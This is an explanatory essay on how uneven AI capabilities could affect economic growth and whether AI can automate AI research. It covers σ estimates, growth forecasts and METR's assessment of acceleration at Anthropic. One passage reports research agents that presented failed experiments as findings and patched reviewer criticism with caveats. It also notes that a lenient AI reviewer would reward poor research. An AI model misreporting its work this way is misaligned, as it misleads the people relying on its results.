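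| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour, if it is a third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all inputs | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all inputs | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The software gain is small in every column, mainly because the industry is small. The 2% share of GDP covers only the output of publishing and software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. But even if software were 5% of GDP, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be only about 5%.

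The assumption that nothing else changes is more important. Software that drove lorries or designed drugs would also automate part of transport and research, but the example leaves this out. The example is therefore useful for estimating what more of today's software would be worth, but much less so for AI that can do new kinds of work.

The gain from automating cognitive labour also depends on what the displaced workers do. Suppose cognitive work and other labour each receive a third of GDP, and capital receives the rest. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 19% if the displaced workers produced nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, the increase would be 48%.

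Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the economist Timothy Taylor, also reports a 19% gain from Jones's essay, but with cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. Those figures imply a σ of about 0.2. With σ at 0.5, replacing half of all inputs would double GDP. Taylor expects any such gain to take decades. Spread over 20 years, a 19% rise would add about 0.9 points a year to growth, which would improve living standards considerably but fall far short of an industrial revolution.

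### The evidence on σ

Economists cannot observe σ directly, so they infer it from how firms respond to prices. Jones and Tonetti start with studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed many such studies and argued for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7 and Young (2025) found about 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates include cases where firms respond to higher wages by automating another task. σ should be lower because it measures substitution between tasks with the division of work held fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits.

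They also note that the share of business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above one, such cheap computing would normally have raised that share. This is good evidence that other work limits the value of computing, but it cannot distinguish a σ of 0.2 from one of 0.7.

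Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 instead in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. That figure comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that some estimates based on occupations are above one. Jones co-wrote both papers. Another version of his work with Tonetti uses 0.2, according to Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor. Economists who agree that weak links matter can therefore disagree about whether replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by a fifth or double it.

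### Forecasts for the next few years

The lowest well-known forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. His estimate doesn't depend on bottlenecks. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the savings on each. For example, if 5% of tasks become 15% cheaper over ten years, the whole economy saves 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year.

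Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year. The 2025 published version of Acemoglu's paper still finds modest gains. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) attribute this to his judgements that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and that most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI. Better models could overturn both judgements, but they would do less to overturn Jones's software example, which already assumes that AI is unlimited.

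Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios without saying how likely each is. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. In the modest scenario, AI raises GDP by 1.6% by 2030, slightly more than Acemoglu's 2025 estimate. In the middle one, it raises GDP by 8.3%. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

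All three scenarios use the same σ, so their results differ because of how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The extreme scenario shows that growth can be very fast for a while despite many remaining bottlenecks, but not that it can last, because most of the gain arrives in about three years and the model stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop there largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

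### Objections about the pace

McCluskey thinks Jones is wrong mainly about how fast automation will spread. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. He argues that the value of σ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

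Their model can show what his forecast requires. When capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows at about

0.5% + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. For 30% growth, machines would have to take over about a sixth of those tasks every year if σ is 0.3, or an eighth if it is 0.5. The historical rate is about a sixtieth. McCluskey is therefore right that the pace matters more than σ within this range, but he needs automation to proceed at seven to ten times its past speed.

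His main evidence for such a break is METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which he expects to extend to physical work. That is a large step, because METR's own time horizons are far shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research, and handling objects in an unfamiliar house is even less like programming.

One of several objections to the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) concerns where inventors direct their effort. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines across all tasks together, but Coey expects inventors to concentrate on bottlenecks because solving one would be so profitable. Inventors have had that incentive for decades, however, because care work and building repairs have long been expensive, and the historical record already includes the slow automation of such work. To speed this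 up, AI would have to make inventors better at solving these problems, as well as more eager to try.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment instead of with the population. The existing model already lets machines fully replace people at any task the machines can do. Digital workers would remove the remaining limit on growth only if they could do the tasks that machines now cannot, so adding them helps most if AI's capability gaps close.

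His objection about joint work is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, not both together, but an electrician could use AI to find a fault and still do the wiring by hand. If AI raised people's productivity at the weakest tasks by 2% a year, long-run growth with permanent bottlenecks would be 2% instead of 0.5%. That would prevent the eventual slowdown, but it would not transform the growth rate.

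*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

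The simulation behind the 5% figure also assumes that AI does all software research, which an AI with a few stubborn weaknesses there could not do. The figure therefore doesn't show that very little automation would be enough. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which automated research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. The scenarios leave out some of the feedback and keep physical tasks as a limit on research, and Korinek and his colleagues regard that estimate as a probable lower bound. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which feedback loops belong in the model.

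### Which work growth depends on

These models treat every task as essential, but the economy might be able to grow without more of some tasks. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, which unlimited growth requires, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. Bara (2025) restates the formal test in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task also does, or when the value of an extra unit of it grows without limit.

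In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy, and growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work, a category that may include live theatre, because automating that work is not worth the computing power. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks much of what people do today could be work of this kind.

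If Restrepo is right, AI could stay bad at many jobs without slowing growth. This strengthens the case that uneven capabilities are enough to transform the economy, but only if the weaknesses are in supplementary work. Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything of economic value given enough computing power, so his result does not cover an AI that permanently fails at one bottleneck task.

Physical work is the strongest candidate for such a task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Much physical work would pass Restrepo's test, because food, buildings and power stations all require it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less in 2030 than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more because AI leaves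 their work scarce.

Robots already do well in controlled surroundings. They weld and paint cars in factories. Driverless taxis carry passengers inside mapped areas, about two decades after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. General-purpose robots are much less proven. McCluskey cites two research systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as signs that software is overcoming the dexterity problem, and thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. But a robot that is dexterous in a demonstration may not work reliably for a whole shift in an unfamiliar building.

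Robots also spread more slowly than software because someone has to build each one. If manufacturers made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built more than 100 million in total by the end of the seventh year. That is slower than copying a model but faster than the reorganisation of factories around electricity, which took 40 years.

Bara tries to estimate how much later AI could automate physical work than cognitive work. His example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. AI could then do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These estimates are very sensitive to the assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, they would fall to about three and 27 years. The calculation also leaves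 out the cost of robots, so it is more useful as an illustration of how long the lag could last than as a forecast.

### What share of tasks each outcome needs

Sustained growth of 30% a year requires AI to do nearly everything. With σ at 0.3, people's share of tasks would have to fall from 19% in 2023 to about 3% within ten years, and then keep falling. Machines would take over about five-sixths of the tasks people do now, including a lot of physical work. A short burst of fast growth requires much less automation, as in the scenario where growth reaches 15% while AI does almost half of cognitive work.

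Machines can do most tasks while people still earn most of the income. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of tasks, but people receive 58% of income because the tasks left to them are scarce and valuable. If AI took over half of the tasks people do today, displaced workers could still move into the other half. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero only after AI can do all the bottleneck work.

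AI can remake particular sectors without automating any minimum share of the whole economy. The effect on a sector depends on how much of its own work AI can take over, such as 90% of the hours in the example of accounts that still need a four-hour review. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive employment is only 4% lower by 2030, but losses could be much larger in a few occupations.

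## Whether uneven AI can automate research

Sustained rapid growth would require AI to overcome many of its weaknesses, but developers might not have to fix each one themselves. If AI became good enough at AI research, it could build systems that fix them. This argument has four premises.

1. AI can become good enough at AI research while it is still weak elsewhere.
2. Automated research makes AI progress faster, which makes the research faster still.
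3. The better AI loses its other weaknesses.
4. AI without those weaknesses transforms the economy.

Few people in this dispute would deny that AI without weaknesses would transform the economy, although firms would still have to reorganise and manufacturers would have to build robots. The other premises are much less certain.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

AI research is a workflow in which someone chooses a question, designs experiments, writes the code, interprets the results and writes them up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do all of this. It used the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting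 when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded each result as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers.

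Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on very small datasets, dropped those ideas within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

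Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the economy slowly. But GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Newer models may do better.

It is also unclear how much AI progress requires this kind of research. Agents have beaten human experts at some tasks with a measurable score, such as making a small language model train faster. If developers can get most of their progress from such tasks, AI could speed up research considerably while people continue to choose the research questions.

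### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research is already done by AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

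The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on research output. If Claude did 26% of the work without supervision and in unlimited quantity, and researchers moved to the other 74%, output could rise by 35% when σ is close to zero, or 2.2-fold at Tadepalli's value of 0.61. The true effect could be smaller because supervision takes time, or larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic has not published its list of tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining work consists of routine jobs or the most important decisions.

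OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Other measures rely on self-reports from staff. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey from earlier in the year and found it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Claude's research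 judgement may therefore be improving too, although making one good decision is easier than directing a project for a week.

### Why the loop needs two kinds of progress

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. He separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks, so doing a task better also counts as an efficiency gain.

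Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers, its AI can do a share α of the tasks, and its computers supply as much work as X researchers. Research output, measured in researchers, can't exceed either of these limits:

L + X

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The lower formula gives the output limit for an economy in which workers move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, 100 researchers using AI can never produce more than 590 could without it, however efficient the AI becomes.

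Capability alone is not enough either. If the computers supply the work of 100 researchers, the laboratory can't produce more than 200 researchers' worth of output even if AI learns to do 99% of the tasks, because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

Progress can keep accelerating without full automation, because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Halving people's share of tasks from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling on progress 5.9-fold, and halving it again to 2.5% raises the ceiling by the same factor. If the share shrinks fast enough, people never hold back progress, even though some tasks always need them. In a related criticism, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

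The speed required depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli calculates a "return" for each kind of progress. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the capability ceiling doubles. Progress accelerates if both returns are above one, because each round of progress more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and eventually slows if either is below one.

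| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that ratio, doubling total research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to sustain acceleration.

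For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with data on how long people take to complete METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that came from better software, because the model holds computing power fixed.

Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but this is not the probability of acceleration, because Tadepalli chose the simulations' ranges to cover the published evidence, some of which is poor. The more dependable result is that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations, which makes it the more likely bottleneck.

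The capability estimate leaves out jaggedness, because it assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did days of engineering but failed at judgements that might take a researcher an hour, such as whether a dataset is large enough to test an idea. If AI stayed bad at such judgements, people's share of the work would stop shrinking, and the acceleration would end.

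A few permanent weaknesses in AI would rule out endless acceleration, but progress could still become much faster before it reached a ceiling. If people always had to do 3% of research tasks, the ceiling would be about 8,000 times the output of the same researchers without AI when σ is 0.61, and about 150 times when σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

### How strong the loop has been

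Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback more directly. They estimate how much more research a laboratory must get done when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × extra research per point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is about one, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. AI gains 6.5 points when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Each point therefore has to raise research output by about 15%.

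Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If they were right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, which would put the true increase per point further below the threshold. They also think each point's effect is growing, so the loop could become strong enough soon.

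If AI can improve only some parts of AI research, the resulting acceleration can be temporary. For example, if two processes each account for half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of model. The resulting "growth spurts" could look like the start of an explosion and then stop.

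### Computing power as a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Laboratories also need computing power for experiments and for training new models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If a laboratory had 100 times as many AI researchers but no more chips, it would have many more ideas to test but fewer chips to test them on, because running the AI researchers would use some of the chips.

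How much a limit on experiments holds back research depends on σ, which measures how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 0.5, ten times as much thinking raises research output only 1.8-fold, and unlimited thinking only doubles it. If σ is 2, ten times as much thinking raises output 4.3-fold, and there is no ceiling. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to estimate σ from laboratories' spending but got inconclusive results. Researchers can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, so σ is probably above zero, but nobody knows whether it is above one.

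Limits on training could matter even more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied improvements that together made training almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, improvements that work equally well at every scale account for only a factor of 2.6. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on the amount of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms but not have enough of it to benefit from them.

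Tadepalli's baseline pools four estimates of efficiency progress, and this choice greatly affects the result. On its own, the estimate that counts only improvements that work at every scale would give an efficiency return of about 0.1. An estimate based on the falling price of running models gives 1.36 and is closer to what his model requires. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because computing power was growing. If that growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

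### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out after both economic models. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

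The main evidence is a version of the Epoch index that Anthropic maintains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other ways of analysing the data gave multiples of 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is also harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models.

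METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. New methods can also speed up progress without automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering.

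Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. If their productivity doubled while the models gained fewer than about five points on the index, the loop passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and a 12-fold productivity gain is hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or computing power and other parts of the research may be limiting the results. The best model was also too new to have affected most of the year's progress.

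METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the full evidence could show competitors how to go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

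METR and Anthropic have since disagreed somewhat about when AI passed Anthropic's warning levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build, and had said a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

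METR's findings make it more likely that AI research is speeding itself up than the September estimate of 9% per point suggested. They do not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require it to continue without more researchers or computing power. Progress could instead settle at twice its old speed.

### Mathematics and drug development

What automated research can achieve outside AI depends partly on how long it takes to check an idea. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI can therefore try thousands of proofs in parallel, discard the ones that fail and learn from the ones that work. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem is worth proving.

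In drug development, AI can propose a molecule in seconds, but people have to make it and test it on cells, animals and patients. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug needs four years of discovery and laboratory work, then eight years of trials and approval. If AI made the discovery and laboratory work instantaneous, each new drug would still take eight years, a third less than the original 12.

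AI could do more to increase the number of new drugs than to make them available sooner. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped developers choose better molecules and the success rate rose from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, though none would arrive sooner. AI might eventually predict drugs' effects well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials, but developers would first need years of trial results to show that the predictions were reliable.

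AI research falls between these two fields. A small experiment can produce a score within hours, but a large training run can take months. Some questions, such as those Kirgis and colleagues used, have no score.

### Repairing the other weaknesses

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not fix AI's other weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The acceleration needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve faster and faster at coding, mathematics and algorithm design but slowly at messier work. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all capabilities. Hanson's doubts about how far skill in mathematics and coding carries over to other work support this view.

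METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it does not settle whether uneven AI can automate research. After almost a year of the faster progress that METR measured, even the best model on Surge AI's tax assignments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, failed most of its attempts. Without earlier models' scores on the same assignments, we can't tell whether progress in tax has been slow or started from a very low level.

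The best reason to expect broader improvement is that one discovery could fix many weaknesses at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working only to raise test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and update itself during use. AI could then learn a client's habits or a firm's old software much as a new employee does. But this discovery may require the kind of open-ended research at which the agents failed, so good engineering might not be enough.

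AI could also create the missing data. It could build simulated firms with records, hidden mistakes and known correct answers, then train other models to prepare the firms' accounts. This would work best where experts agree on what a good result looks like, and less well for tasks such as reassuring an upset client, because the simulated client would be only as realistic as the model playing it.

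For tasks without a clear measure of success, AI could judge the results. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either of their two papers, which suggests that models may be better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it. If so, developers could use the reviews to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, so training a model to satisfy it would have rewarded poor research.

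Some feedback takes time to arrive, however good the AI is. But if 10,000 copies of a model each judged whether a different customer would pay a debt, they could learn from 10,000 outcomes a year later, more than most accountants see in a career. AI could become very good at common judgements once many firms use it and share the results. It would learn much more slowly about rare decisions, such as whether to merge two hospitals, because there are few cases and the results can take years.
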